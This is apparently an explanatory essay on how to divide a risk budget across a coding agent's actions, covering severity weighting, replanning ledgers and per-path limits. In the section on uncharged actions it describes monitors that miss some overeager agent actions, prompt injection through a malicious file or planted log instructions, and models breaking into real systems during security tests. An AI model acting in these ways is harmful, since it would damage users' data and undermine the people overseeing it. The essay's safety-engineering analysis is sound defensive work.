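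One more unit of risk at action i saves kᵢ/δᵢ units of checking. Setting this saving equal to λ for every action gives δᵢ = kᵢ/λ. The k values sum to 17 + 15 = 32, so with a 1% budget, λ is 32/0.01 = 3,200. Each change gets 0.031% risk and each grave action gets 0.156%.

So the three actions that could ruin the company get five times as much risk as the edits to configuration files. The arithmetic is right, because grave actions take more effort to check and a lost database uses up no more of the risk budget than a botched edit. The plan with the least total checking effort therefore saves on database checks. If all the actions had the same k, the rule would split the risk equally.

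Compared with an equal split of the same 1%, the optimisation saves 9 of 243 units of checking but raises the grave actions' total risk from 0.15% to 0.47%. A designer who does not distinguish between kinds of violation may well be better off not optimising.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also finds that counting errors and weighing them by severity can give different results. It compares ways of choosing which answers to review when only a fifth can be reviewed. Two rankings scored almost the same for wrong answers let through (0.605 and 0.600), but their severity scores were 0.549 and 0.668, where lower is better.

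### Weighting by severity

The obvious repair is to count a grave violation for more. Give each action a severity sᵢ, the harm done if it causes a violation, and limit the expected harm H instead of the probability:

$$\sum_i s_i\,\delta_i \le H .$$

Suppose a violation by a change has severity 1, a violation by a grave action has severity 100, and the owner accepts an expected harm of 0.2 per episode. That equals one violation by a change every five episodes, or one by a grave action every 500, on average.

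The rule becomes kᵢ/(sᵢδᵢ) = λ, where λ is now the checking saved per unit of *harm* and equals 32/0.2 = 160. Each change gets a risk of 1/160, or 0.625%, and each grave action gets 5/16,000, or 0.031%. The order has reversed, and a change may now carry twenty times the risk of a grave action.

An equal cap on all 20 actions that uses the same harm budget would be 0.2/317, or 0.063%. It would require 236 units of checking instead of 207, and the total grave risk would be 0.19% instead of 0.09%. The equal cap is worse on both measures because it requires a lot of checking on edits that the agent could undo.

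An expected-harm budget is also unaffected by the overlap between violations that makes a probability budget too strict. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each violation, its expected value is exactly the sum, over all actions, of sᵢ times the action's actual risk, whether or not the violations tend to happen together.

For language-model agents, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) charges each action for the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery, so a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract use very different amounts of the budget. In a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, this allowed more useful work than a flat cap at the same level of safety. Concentrating effort on high-impact cases also seems to help in testing. With a budget of 50 trials, the best method in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026)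 achieved 86.1% of the impact-weighted failure discovery possible with perfect knowledge, compared with 24.9% for an equal spread of trials. Some of that gap is expected, because the score uses the same impact weights that guide the search, and the method also learns from each trial.

The problem with the severity-weighted plan is that it allows many small accidents. The 17 changes now each carry a 0.625% risk of failure, so the probability that something goes wrong in a run is about 10%, though almost all of these accidents would be minor. Over a hundred repairs, that means about ten or eleven botched changes. The owner accepted this rate by setting H at 0.2, perhaps without realising it, and users may lose patience with the agent long before it destroys a database.

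### Separate budgets for separate harms

The owner can instead set one limit for each class of harm. Suppose the limits per episode are a 5% probability of a minor violation and a 0.1% probability of a grave one. The rule applies within each class, so each change gets 0.294% and each grave action 0.033%. Checking takes 219 units.

| Rule | Each change | Each grave action | Checking cost | Any violation (at most) | Grave violation (at most) | Expected harm |
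|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% probability, equal split | 0.050% | 0.050% | 243 | 1.0% | 0.15% | 0.16 |
| 1% probability, cheapest split | 0.031% | 0.156% | 234 | 1.0% | 0.47% | 0.47 |
| Harm of 0.2, equal cap | 0.063% | 0.063% | 236 | 1.3% | 0.19% | 0.20 |
| Harm of 0.2, cheapest split | 0.625% | 0.031% | 207 | 10.7% | 0.09% | 0.20 |
| Separate limits of 5% and 0.1% | 0.294% | 0.033% | 219 | 5.1% | 0.10% | 0.15 |

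The separate limits seem best for measuring an agent, since the owner can see what each one permits. A single harm budget with the same expected harm of 0.15 would need about 217 units of checking, only 1% less than the separate limits, and would allow an 8% chance of some violation.

Aviation has long worked this way. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the more severe a failure is, the less probable it must be. A European rule for aircraft that take off vertically allows a catastrophic failure a probability of one in a billion per flight hour in the strictest category, and a minor failure one in a thousand. In the US, the FAA's guidance in *AC 25.1309 1B* likewise distinguishes failures with no safety effect from minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic ones. The European figures are limits per flight hour, not for a whole flight.

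Ono extends the market for risk to several limits at once. In one of his examples, two aircraft have to land at the same airport. The limit is 1% for missing the time window, 0.1% for each aircraft entering a no-fly zone, and 0.0001% for a collision. Each kind of risk becomes a separate good with its own price. Finding the prices is harder because changing one can alter the demand for the other risks. The method that reliably finds a single price does not work for several at once, but other methods can find them under stronger conditions.

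### Can severities share one scale?

Many people will object to the number 100, because a lost database, a privacy breach and an hour of downtime are different kinds of harm, and it isn't obvious that any exchange rate between them means much. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler let the charge be a list of separate amounts when money, data loss, availability and legal exposure have no common unit.

But a plain probability budget has an exchange rate too, because it sets every severity to 1. Someone who uses one to avoid choosing weights is therefore weighting databases and configuration files equally, which is much stranger than weighting them 100 to 1.

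Separate budgets still imply an exchange rate between minor and grave violations, even if the owner never states one. In the example with limits of 5% and 0.1%, allowing one more percentage point of minor risk would save about 3.4 units of checking, while one more point of grave risk would save 150, if those rates of saving held. At the margin, the owner is therefore treating one grave violation as equal to 44 minor ones. An owner who thinks the figure should be nearer 100 should tighten the grave limit or relax the minor one. This seems to partly answer the objection, because the owner can set limits that feel right for each harm and then check whether they can defend the implied trade.

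The weights also don't need to be precise. If the designer assumes grave violations are 100 times as bad as minor ones, and they are really 300 times as bad, the expected harm is 0.39, about twice what the owner wanted. Under the plain 1% budget, the split that needs the least checking would produce an expected harm of 1.41. Correcting the mistake would take about 16 more units of checking.

The size of the risk scores matters as well as their order. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives an agent's tools risk scores of 0, 1 and 4 and multiplies them by a weight λ when choosing a sequence of calls. It argues that the exact value of 4 is unimportant, so long as the high score is well above the medium one and a single irreversible action never scores better than a limited chain of reversible ones. But with a score of 4, that chain has to be very short. Every call also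 adds one unit to the total, so four medium-risk calls already score worse than one high-risk call. With a score of 100, the agent would accept a much longer chain of medium-risk calls to avoid a high-risk one.

Even with better weights, expected harm is still an average, so a small chance of a disaster can have the same value as a large chance of a nuisance. Some experiments on agents use measures of the worst outcomes instead.

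### Letting the reward set the limit

So far the owner has fixed the risk limit without regard to what the task is worth, but Ayton and Williams argue that people accept more risk for a mission that will achieve more. Their example is a vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. A low fixed limit keeps it away from obstacles even when the best samples are next to them, while a high one lets it pass very close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better.

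A *risk-bounding function* δ(R) replaces the fixed budget and gives the permitted probability of failure for each expected reward R. The function never falls as R grows, and it rises at a constant or decreasing rate. In some tests δ(R) is 0.002R, so a plan with an expected reward of 4 may have a 0.8% chance of failure.

This makes planning harder, because a good outcome on one branch of the plan raises the expected reward and so permits more risk on an unrelated branch. Ayton and Williams get round it with a condition that the planner can check on one history at a time, a history being one possible sequence of actions and results. If the actions in a history have immediate risks r₁, …, rₙ and none of them fails, its score is

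$$q(h) = \frac{1-\prod_i (1-r_i)}{\prod_i (1-r_i)} .$$

A history that ends in failure scores zero. The numerator is the chance of failing at some step, and the denominator raises the scores of safe histories to offset the zeros. With a single action of risk r, the safe history has probability 1 − r and score r/(1 − r), so the average score is r, which is the plan's risk. Ayton and Williams prove that the average score equals the plan's risk for longer plans too.

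The planner then requires q(h) ≤ δ(R(h)) for every history, where R(h) adds up the expected rewards of the actions in it. Averaging over histories gives

$$\text{risk} = \mathbb{E}[q(h)] \le \mathbb{E}[\delta(R(h))] \le \delta(\mathbb{E}[R(h)]) ,$$

and the last term is the limit for the plan's expected reward. The final inequality holds because δ(R) rises ever more slowly or in a straight line, so the average of its values can't exceed its value at the average. The condition is stricter than necessary, since some plans that break it on one history would still be safe enough overall.

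In return, the planner can discard a bad history without looking at the rest of the plan. Ayton and Williams tested this on a game with three slot machines, each with a small chance of breaking and ending the game. A version that searches every history ran 50 to 600 times faster than linear programming, a standard exact method. For games of two to eight plays, its expected reward was at most 3.3% below the best possible.

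Vulcan samples histories instead of searching them all. For games of ten plays, it took 310 seconds to return complete plans reliably. This was 11.3 times faster than an established search method called RAO\*, but the plans were on average 1.2% worse. For games of up to seven plays, RAO\* was about twice as fast as Vulcan.

In the largest test, which had about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible histories, Vulcan produced a plan in three minutes. The plan sends a vehicle through a narrow gap between obstacles if its early measurements are promising, and away from it if they are poor. Vulcan can't have examined more than a tiny fraction of those histories, and when it stops early, its guarantee covers only the part of the plan it has explored.

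A risk-bounding function for a coding agent would allow more risk when restoring a service that is down than when tidying its code. The function doesn't distinguish a lost database from a broken configuration file, so the owner would still need to assign a severity to each harm or use a separate function for each class of harm.

It also only partly solves the problem of the vehicle that passes very close to obstacles for almost no extra reward. The function compares the total risk with the total reward. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 and a risk of 0.1%, and another has a reward of 10.01 and a risk of 1.9%. With a limit of 0.002R, both are allowed, and Vulcan would choose the second, taking on 1.8 percentage points more risk for a gain of 0.01. To prevent this, the owner would have to set a penalty for each unit of risk as well as a limit.

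## What happens to the budget when the agent replans or learns something new?

The methods described so far divide the budget before the run begins, but most agents don't follow one plan to the end. They replan as they see the results of their actions, sometimes after every step. Control engineers call this *receding-horizon control*. The planner works out the next N steps, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. This lets the agent handle surprises well, but the designer has to decide what risk limit to give each new plan.

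### A fresh limit for every plan

Giving every plan the same risk limit can make the agent exceed its risk budget for the episode. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that has to take two sharp curves as fast as possible, with at most a 10% chance of crashing on the whole track. The first curve carries a 10% risk at 100 mph, and the second carries a 10% risk at 90 mph. Both are safe at 70 mph, and the car has no other speeds.

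The best plan at the start is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70, which uses exactly 10%. If the car gets round the first curve, the planner plans again with a fresh 10%, and now the best plan takes the second curve at 90. Neither plan breaks the limit, but the chance of a crash is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.19 .$$

Each plan takes its risk first and is careful later, and the car only ever carries out the first part.

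Scaling the limit to the length of the plan doesn't solve this. Suppose that the mission has T steps and a budget of δ, and that each plan looks N steps ahead. A proportional limit for one plan is δN/T, which averages δ/T per step. But Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case the planner spends the whole limit on the first step of every plan. Over T steps the risk can then reach

$$T \times \frac{\delta N}{T} = N\delta ,$$

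or N times the budget.

If the coding agent with 200 actions and a 1% budget plans ten actions ahead, each plan may carry a risk of 0.05%. In the worst case, every action uses the full 0.05%, and the episode risk is about 10%. If the agent instead replans the whole repair before each action and allows each plan the full 1%, it has only a per-step limit of 1%, which permits an episode risk of 87%, as calculated earlier.

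### Keeping a ledger

Huang and colleagues repair this with a method they call Risk-Budget RHC, where RHC stands for receding-horizon control. It keeps a *risk ledger*, a running balance of the budget that remains:

1. Set the balance to the episode budget.
2. Look for a plan for the next N steps whose total risk fits within the balance. At each step, count both the risk of a violation there and the risk of carrying out the fallback from there.
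3. If such a plan exists, carry out its first action and subtract both of that action's risks from the balance.
4. If no such plan exists, carry out the fallback. For a vehicle, this means braking hard and then standing still until a plan fits again.
5. Observe the result and return to the second line with whatever balance remains.

On the racetrack, the first curve uses up the whole risk budget, so the car has to take the second at 70 and the total risk stays at 10%. Saving the budget for the second curve might have been better, but how to hold budget back is a separate problem.

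The fallback keeps the agent from getting stuck. Without it, the agent could use the last of its budget to reach a state from which every way out is risky. Under this rule, the agent always sets aside enough budget for the way out before it takes a step. Suppose the coding agent has 0.3% left and wants to run a migration that carries a 0.2% risk. If rolling the migration back would carry another 0.15%, the agent can't start, even though the migration alone would fit within the budget.

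This is quite cautious, since the agent budgets for a fallback at every step and seldom uses one. The planner can offset some of this caution by doing a strict calculation only for the first step of each plan, because it will recalculate the later steps before carrying them out. For those steps, it can use an optimistic forecast of what it will learn on the way.

The method also needs a safe fallback. Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe even if someone drives into it. Stopping is less useful to a coding agent halfway through a database migration, because the database may be unusable until someone finishes or undoes the migration.

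Huang and colleagues also let the designer add a fixed amount c to the ledger at every step, which changes the guarantee for T steps from δ to δ + cT. That suits a truck that drives all day, but an agent with a fixed episode budget should set c to zero.

### The driving tests

In the first test, two bus-sized vehicles meet at a T-junction in a simulated trailer yard. The planner chooses one vehicle's speed while the other turns left across its path. Each run lasts 25 seconds, with a new plan every second and a budget of 1%. Huang and colleagues ran four planners 1,000 times each.

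| Planner | Collision rate (limit 1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, never revised | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh limit | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans with a fresh limit and optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Replans with a ledger | 1.0% | 24.02 |

In theory, the planner in the second row can exceed the risk budget, but it had the fewest collisions here. Huang and colleagues explain that the scenario contains only one risky event, so the planner has no further risk to take when its limit is renewed. The planner also leaves a wide margin because it assumes it will get no new observations after it starts, which they compare to driving with closed eyes. Its accumulated risk still passed 1% in some runs, whereas the ledger planner's never did.

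Huang and colleagues interpret the ledger planner's 1.0% collision rate as a sign that it uses all the risk it is allowed, but that figure is based on about ten collisions, and the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. The evidence against the optimistic planner is also weak, since a planner with a true rate of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in about 8% of such tests. The ledger planner had about ten times as many collisions as the planner in the second row, and its cost was less than 1% lower. An operator who looked only at this test would probably choose the planner with the fresh limit.

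The second test has a budget of one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to roughly one collision per year of operation, about the rate of human drivers in trailer yards. The vehicle has to turn left behind one truck while a second truck approaches. The second truck will turn right with 70% probability and otherwise go straight. The ledger planner's cost was 9.6% lower than that of the planner with a fresh limit and no optimistic forecasts. The optimistic planner did about as well as the ledger planner, so most of the reduction probably came from the forecasts, which the ledger makes safe to use.

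No planner had a collision in 1,000 runs, but that is too few runs to show that a planner meets a limit of one in a million. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof and on the model of how other trucks move.

Huang and colleagues also tested the planner on a real truck of the heaviest US class, with simulated trucks as obstacles. The truck had to turn right into an aisle while a simulated truck came towards it. The planner replanned 20 times a second and stayed within its budget, using most of it at the turn, when the other truck turned too. The starting budget was one in 100,000 and each step added a top-up of one in a million, so after ten steps the total budget granted had doubled.

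### Does surviving a risk earn it back?

Suppose the coding agent has a 1% risk budget and runs a migration that carries a 0.5% risk. If the migration succeeds, the agent regains some of that 0.5%, but not all of it. Restoring the full 1% because nothing went wrong would repeat the racetrack error.

*Execution risk* is the probability of at least one violation from the present step to the end of the episode. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, show how to calculate it one step at a time. A run can fail now, with probability r. Otherwise, with probability 1 − r, it survives and may fail later. If R′ is the average risk later for the runs that survive, the execution risk is

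$$R = r + (1-r)\,R' .$$

The designer requires R ≤ δ, so the risk that remains available after surviving is

$$R' \le \frac{\delta - r}{1-r} .$$

With δ = 1% and r = 0.5%, the budget left after the migration is 0.5025%. Out of a million runs, 10,000 may contain a violation. The migration uses up 5,000 of those, which leaves 5,000 for the 995,000 runs that survived it, or slightly more than 0.5% of them.

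So surviving adds 0.0025 of a percentage point to the remaining budget. Even if the agent makes this correction after every action, the corrections to a 1% budget total at most about 0.005 points, so Huang and colleagues lose almost nothing by simply subtracting. The correction matters more with large budgets. If an operator accepts a 20% chance of losing a vehicle and the vehicle survives a 10% risk, 11.1% is left, whereas subtraction would leave 10%.

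### Searching with execution risk

The same recursion lets a planner look ahead over everything it might learn. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) used it in *RAO\** for agents that can't observe the state of the world directly and have to work with probabilities. Their algorithm, also called RAO\*, searches for the plan with the best expected performance among those whose execution risk stays within the limit. They tested it on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents.

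In *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the planner builds a search tree whose branches are the actions it could take and the observations that could follow. It uses an estimate of future value to find promising branches and an estimate of future risk to cut off dangerous ones. The risk estimate must never exceed the true risk, or the planner could discard plans that are safe enough.

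An estimate that is never too high is often too low, and later criticism concerns what follows from that. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, write out a version of the pruning test. If observation j has probability wⱼ and would leave the agent facing an immediate risk rⱼ, the planner keeps an action only if

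$$\sum_j w_j r_j \;\le\; \frac{\delta - r}{1-r} .$$

The right-hand side is the budget that remains after the agent survives. The left-hand side counts only the next step's risk, so an action can pass the test and still break the limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the planner then has to recheck every action that passes, which takes time. The test's omission of later risk doesn't make the finished plan unsafe, and *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) still describes RAO\* as returning optimal plans that satisfy the constraint.

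The low estimate is more serious for an agent that has to act before the search is finished. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. The search stops before it has looked at one of the states, counts the risk from there as zero, and reports a risk of 1/4 for a plan whose true risk is 3/4. Ayton and Williams point out that good estimates are hard to construct in an unfamiliar environment and that, without them, RAO\* may have to go through every possible plan. A language-model agent will usually face this problem.

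Chatterjee and colleagues fix this with a planner that starts by assuming the risk is 100% and lowers the estimate only as it finds paths that end well. When time runs out, the estimate is therefore too high instead of too low. If the planner still can't show that the risk is within the limit, it reports this and chooses the least risky action it has found. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) searches backwards from places where a solar-powered rover would be safe, so the risk from each point is known when the planner reaches it and doesn't change as the search continues.

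### Does good news free up budget?

Besides learning that it has survived so far, the agent may learn something about the risks ahead. Suppose the coding agent has to run a migration and will first check whether last night's backup can be restored. There is a 50% chance that it can, in which case the migration can't cause lasting damage. If it can't, the agent will run the migration anyway, with a 2% risk. The plan's total risk is half of 2%, or 1%, which equals the budget.

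The check succeeds. The agent now has a plan with no risk at all and, it seems, an untouched budget of 1%, so it decides to delete some old files at a risk of 1%. If it follows that policy whenever the check succeeds, the total risk is

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 1.5\% .$$

The budget wasn't untouched. The plan could accept 2% in the bad case only because it took no risk in the good one.

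The agent would have been allowed to plan for a 1% risk in both cases, which also averages 1%, but it had to choose that before the check. Afterwards it can't lower the risk in the bad case to offset the risk from the files, because the bad case hasn't happened.

Wang and Gros state the general principle in terms of safety. Let Qₖ be the probability, given everything known after step k, that the whole run will be free of violations, and set it to zero if there has already been one. If the agent sticks to its plan, then

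$$\mathbb{E}[Q_k] = Q_0 .$$

New information can raise or lower Qₖ, but the average of Qₖ over the possible outcomes stays the same. In the backup example, Qₖ starts at 99% and moves to either 100% or 98%. The average also stays the same in the migration example, because Qₖ rises from 99% to 99.4975% in the runs that survive and falls to zero in the runs that fail.

An agent that replans can use this to set its new limit. Wang and Gros's rule is

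$$S_k = \gamma_k \times \Pr(\text{the old plan stays safe from here on}),$$

where Sₖ is the safety the new plan must offer and γₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses in advance. If γₖ is 1, the new plan must be at least as safe as the old one would have been from the current state. After a successful check, the coding agent's old plan is completely safe, so the new one must be too, and the agent may not delete the files. After a failed check the old plan is 98% safe, and the new one need only match that.

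Keeping the old plan always satisfies the rule, so the agent can never end up without a permitted plan. If the first plan has safety S₀, the whole run has safety of at least

$$S_0 \times \gamma_1 \times \gamma_2 \times \dots \times \gamma_{N-1} .$$

A designer who wants the agent to be able to take new risks after good news can set some of the γs below 1, but the first plan must then be safer. With a 1% budget and a single replanning at γ = 0.995, the first plan may carry a risk of 0.5025%. If there are 199 replannings with equal γs that multiply to 0.995, each may give up only about 0.0025% of the old plan's safety. The designer therefore still has to divide a budget, now among changes of plan instead of steps.

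Wang and Gros tested the rule on a simple simulated system with 11 steps. They set S₀ to 98% and every γ to 0.99, which guarantees at least an 88.63% chance of staying safe throughout the mission. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% stayed safe, so the system used only about a hundredth of the risk it was allowed. They attribute this to how they turned the limit into constraints, which samples many possible disturbances and requires the plan to withstand all of them. The guarantee held, but the test does little to show that their approach is better in practice than the union bound, since their main complaint about the union bound was that it wastes allowed risk.

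The rule also requires the planner to estimate, after every step, how safe the old plan would be from the new state. This estimate may be hard to get. Wang and Gros get it by simulating the rest of the mission many times, but a coding agent has no simulator of its production database.

### Every path or the average

The backup plan accepts a 2% risk when the check fails, which is twice the budget. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the owner meant by 1%. An *average* budget limits the mean risk across everything the agent might learn, so low risk on one branch can offset high risk on another. A *per-path* budget requires the agent to stay within 1% whatever it learns, counting the risks it has already taken.

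The difference becomes extreme when bad news is unlikely. An average budget of 1% lets the policies of Schmid and colleagues ignore safety in one situation out of a hundred. If the backup check failed that rarely, the agent could respond to each failure by running a migration certain to destroy the database, and most owners would be appalled to learn they had agreed to this.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) call such behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a rover in a cave can choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward but a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks does 10 units of damage to the wheels. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the expected damage may not exceed 5. The expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it indicates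 clear ground. The average is 5, so the best plan under a limit on the average is to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor shows. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters tunnel A after the sensor has indicated rocks, when its expected damage is above the limit and the other tunnel would have kept it within the limit.

Replanning can lower the reward. When the sensor indicates rocks, the rover has done no damage and still has its full damage limit of 5, so it replans to avoid tunnel A. But it went there only because the first plan was to drive in whatever the sensor showed. In simulation, the original plan earned a reward of 12, and the rover that replanned earned 6.12. Choosing tunnel B at the start would have earned 10.

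Ho and colleagues propose a per-path limit instead. At every point, the expected damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must stay within the original limit. The planner can enforce this by keeping a ledger, from which it subtracts the expected damage of each action as the rover takes it. They compared this planner with two that use an average limit, one of which replans using the ledger's balance.

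| Task | Average limit: runs overspent | Average limit: reward | With replanning: runs overspent | With replanning: reward | Per-path limit: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tunnels | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
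| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Larger cave | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

A run counts as overspent if the ledger's balance falls below zero. The per-path planner never overspent. The average-limit planner overspent in a third to three quarters of runs, although its average cost was close to or below the limit on every task. It was not designed to keep every run within budget, so the table shows how often the two standards conflict more than it shows a fault in the planner.

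The per-path planner lost only 2% of the reward on the medium rock-sampling task but more than a third on the small and large ones, so Ho and colleagues are generous in calling its rewards competitive. Some of the loss may come from their algorithm, which they say scales less well and which had five minutes to find each plan.

The replanning columns matter most for a designer adding a ledger to an existing agent. Replanning with the correct remaining budget usually reduced budget overruns but rarely eliminated them. Each new plan presumably still had to meet that budget only on average over what the agent might learn next, so after enough bad luck the agent had no action left that fit within it. Huang and colleagues avoid this by requiring, before every action, a fallback that fits within the remaining budget.

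Per-path budgets have an awkward case too. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) discuss a system that may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. It has an even chance of entering a region where it will spend 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses between two options, and the one with the higher reward would put it in bad states 10% of the time. An agent that started at this choice could take that option, which is within the limit. But for an agent that started earlier, the average with the 20% region would be 15%, which exceeds it, so Chong and colleagues calculate that the limit at the choice falls to 5%.

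The agent therefore has to give up the better option because of a misfortune that didn't happen and no longer can. A per-path limit doesn't help, because the unlucky region breaks it whatever the agent plans. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should cover only what the agent can control. For the coding agent, that would mean leaving the risk of a data-centre fire out of the budget. Otherwise, the agent would have to compensate for that risk by being more careful with the database.

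Zhitnikov and Indelman give a case with three equally likely observations, after which the agent would be 10%, 100% and 100% safe. The average is 70%, so the plan meets a 70% safety requirement even though one of the observations would leave the agent with a 90% chance of being unsafe. They would set a safety threshold for each observation and let the designer choose what share of observations may leave the agent below it. If that share is zero, the agent must meet the threshold after every observation.

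For most software agents, a per-path budget seems the better choice, mainly because the agent has much less to remember. An average budget needs a separate allowance for each thing the agent might learn. Chatterjee and colleagues' planner stores these allowances, and after each observation it replaces its limit with the amount the plan had set aside for that observation. In the backup example, it would store 0% for a working backup and 2% for a broken one. A coding agent can't list every error message it might see, let alone give each a probability. With a per-path budget, the agent stores only the remaining balance, and what it learns changes only how much of that balance its next actions use.

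The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to stop when an average budget would let it continue. With 1% risk left in the budget and a broken backup, it can't run the migration at a 2% risk. It has to make a new backup first or ask someone. An owner who would rather have the service running again can raise the budget, knowing that they are accepting a 2% risk.

A per-path ledger also doesn't restore any budget when a past risk turns out to have been harmless. Suppose the agent deletes some old backups at a risk of 0.2% and later finds complete copies on another server. The 0.2% still counts against the budget, because the agent didn't know about the copies when it acted, and in some other run they won't be there. The size of each deduction therefore depends on what the agent knew at the time, so it matters a good deal which actions are counted and when.

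## Which actions should draw on the budget, and when should they be charged?

If the coding agent's 180 reads and sandbox trials really are harmless, only the other 20 actions need a share of the 1% budget, and the equal allowance per action rises from 0.005% to 0.05%. The bound on total risk stays at 1%, because an action that can't cause a violation adds zero to the union bound.

An allowance of 0.05% still doesn't permit the database migration, which has a 0.2% risk. But the agent can now charge 0.2% for each of the three grave actions, which leaves 0.4% for the 17 reversible changes, or about 0.024% each.

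### When an action can go uncharged

An action's low risk doesn't exempt it from the budget, because 180 small risks still add up. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) exempts an action only if controls outside the agent make the violation unreachable with the agent's capabilities. Wang's example is work in a copy of a code repository with no network access.

Whether an action needs a charge depends on what counts as a violation. For the coding agent, a violation is lasting damage to the service or its data, so reading a log needs no charge as long as the agent's credentials for that system don't let it write. If the owner also counted a leak of customer data as a violation, reading a log that contains such data might need a charge.

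Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which describes a sandbox for the company's coding agent Claude Code, explains that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. A hijacked agent could send out private keys if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and reach the network if it could access every file. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also cover any program the agent starts.

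A monitor that looks for dangerous actions doesn't meet Wang's condition. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that every probabilistic defence misses some cases, and reports that the company's automatic approval mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. Such a monitor can justify a smaller charge, but not zero charge.

Sandboxes fail too. Anthropic describes one case in which a malicious file led an agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to let the agent reach. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly offline environment to the internet.

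A designer who doubts that a sandbox is fully isolated can charge the budget once for that risk. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the coding agent's sandbox is connected to production. The sandbox trials can do damage only if that connection exists, so a single charge of 0.1% covers them all. Charging 0.1% for every trial would use up the whole 1% budget after ten trials.

An action that draws nothing from the budget can also make a later one more dangerous. If a log file contains instructions planted by an attacker, an agent that reads it may then delete the wrong backups. Reading the file still draws nothing, but the charge for the deletion has to take the reading into account. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies a version of this rule in a program that sorts agents' actions by how well someone could undo them. Once the agent has read any data, the program moves every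 call that could send data out to the most serious class, unless the destination is on an approved list.

### How many actions are irreversible?

The example has three grave actions out of 200, or 1.5%. The best check on this figure is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 0.8% of those calls appeared to be irreversible, or 1.6 in 200. The example is somewhat pessimistic, but it has the right order of magnitude.

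The 0.8% figure is rough because Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify each call in isolation, and couldn't always tell whether a call was real or part of a test. Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily serious. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which rarely does a company grave harm.

In the example, 20 of the 200 actions are charged, or 10%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI, where 720 of 10,000 actions by coding agents had to leave the sandbox, or about 14 in 200. The ratio depends on the task and the sandbox's configuration, according to the paper.

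Agents that do other kinds of work may need charges much more often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their program to 1,209 recorded benchmark runs in which nobody attacked the agent. It would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. Their rule requires approval for any call that the agent could not exactly undo or that might leak data, so it covers many actions an owner would consider minor.

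The share may also be growing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that tools that modify something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. These figures count downloads, not calls, and include tools that only edit files, many of which could run in a sandbox.

Two hundred actions is a long episode by current standards. The sessions collected for *TraceDance* (2026) average 52.4 tool calls in Claude Code and 22.2 in OpenClaw, another agent. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an average Claude Code session contains about 0.4 irreversible calls, so most sessions may contain none.

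### What "reversible" leaves out

The 17 reversible changes are harder to classify than the reads or the database migration. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

An edit to a configuration file under version control meets the first two conditions. It fails the third if the edit introduced wrong prices and customers have already placed orders at those prices. Restoring the file can also do harm. In experiments, putting back a saved copy erased work that someone else had added after the agent's edit.

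*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes actions that are final even though the agent can technically undo them. In one of its tasks, a change needs approval from a review board. An agent that makes the change without approval can reset the database entry afterwards, but that doesn't supply the missing approval. A charge based only on which tool the agent uses would not account for this.

People will also disagree about individual tools. Sufi reviewed 148 of the program's classifications, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the program's in 75 cases, were more serious in 67 and were less serious in six. It seems safest to give the 17 changes a small charge, as the example does, and to reserve a zero charge for actions that can't reach the live service's data.

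### Progressive Risk Vesting

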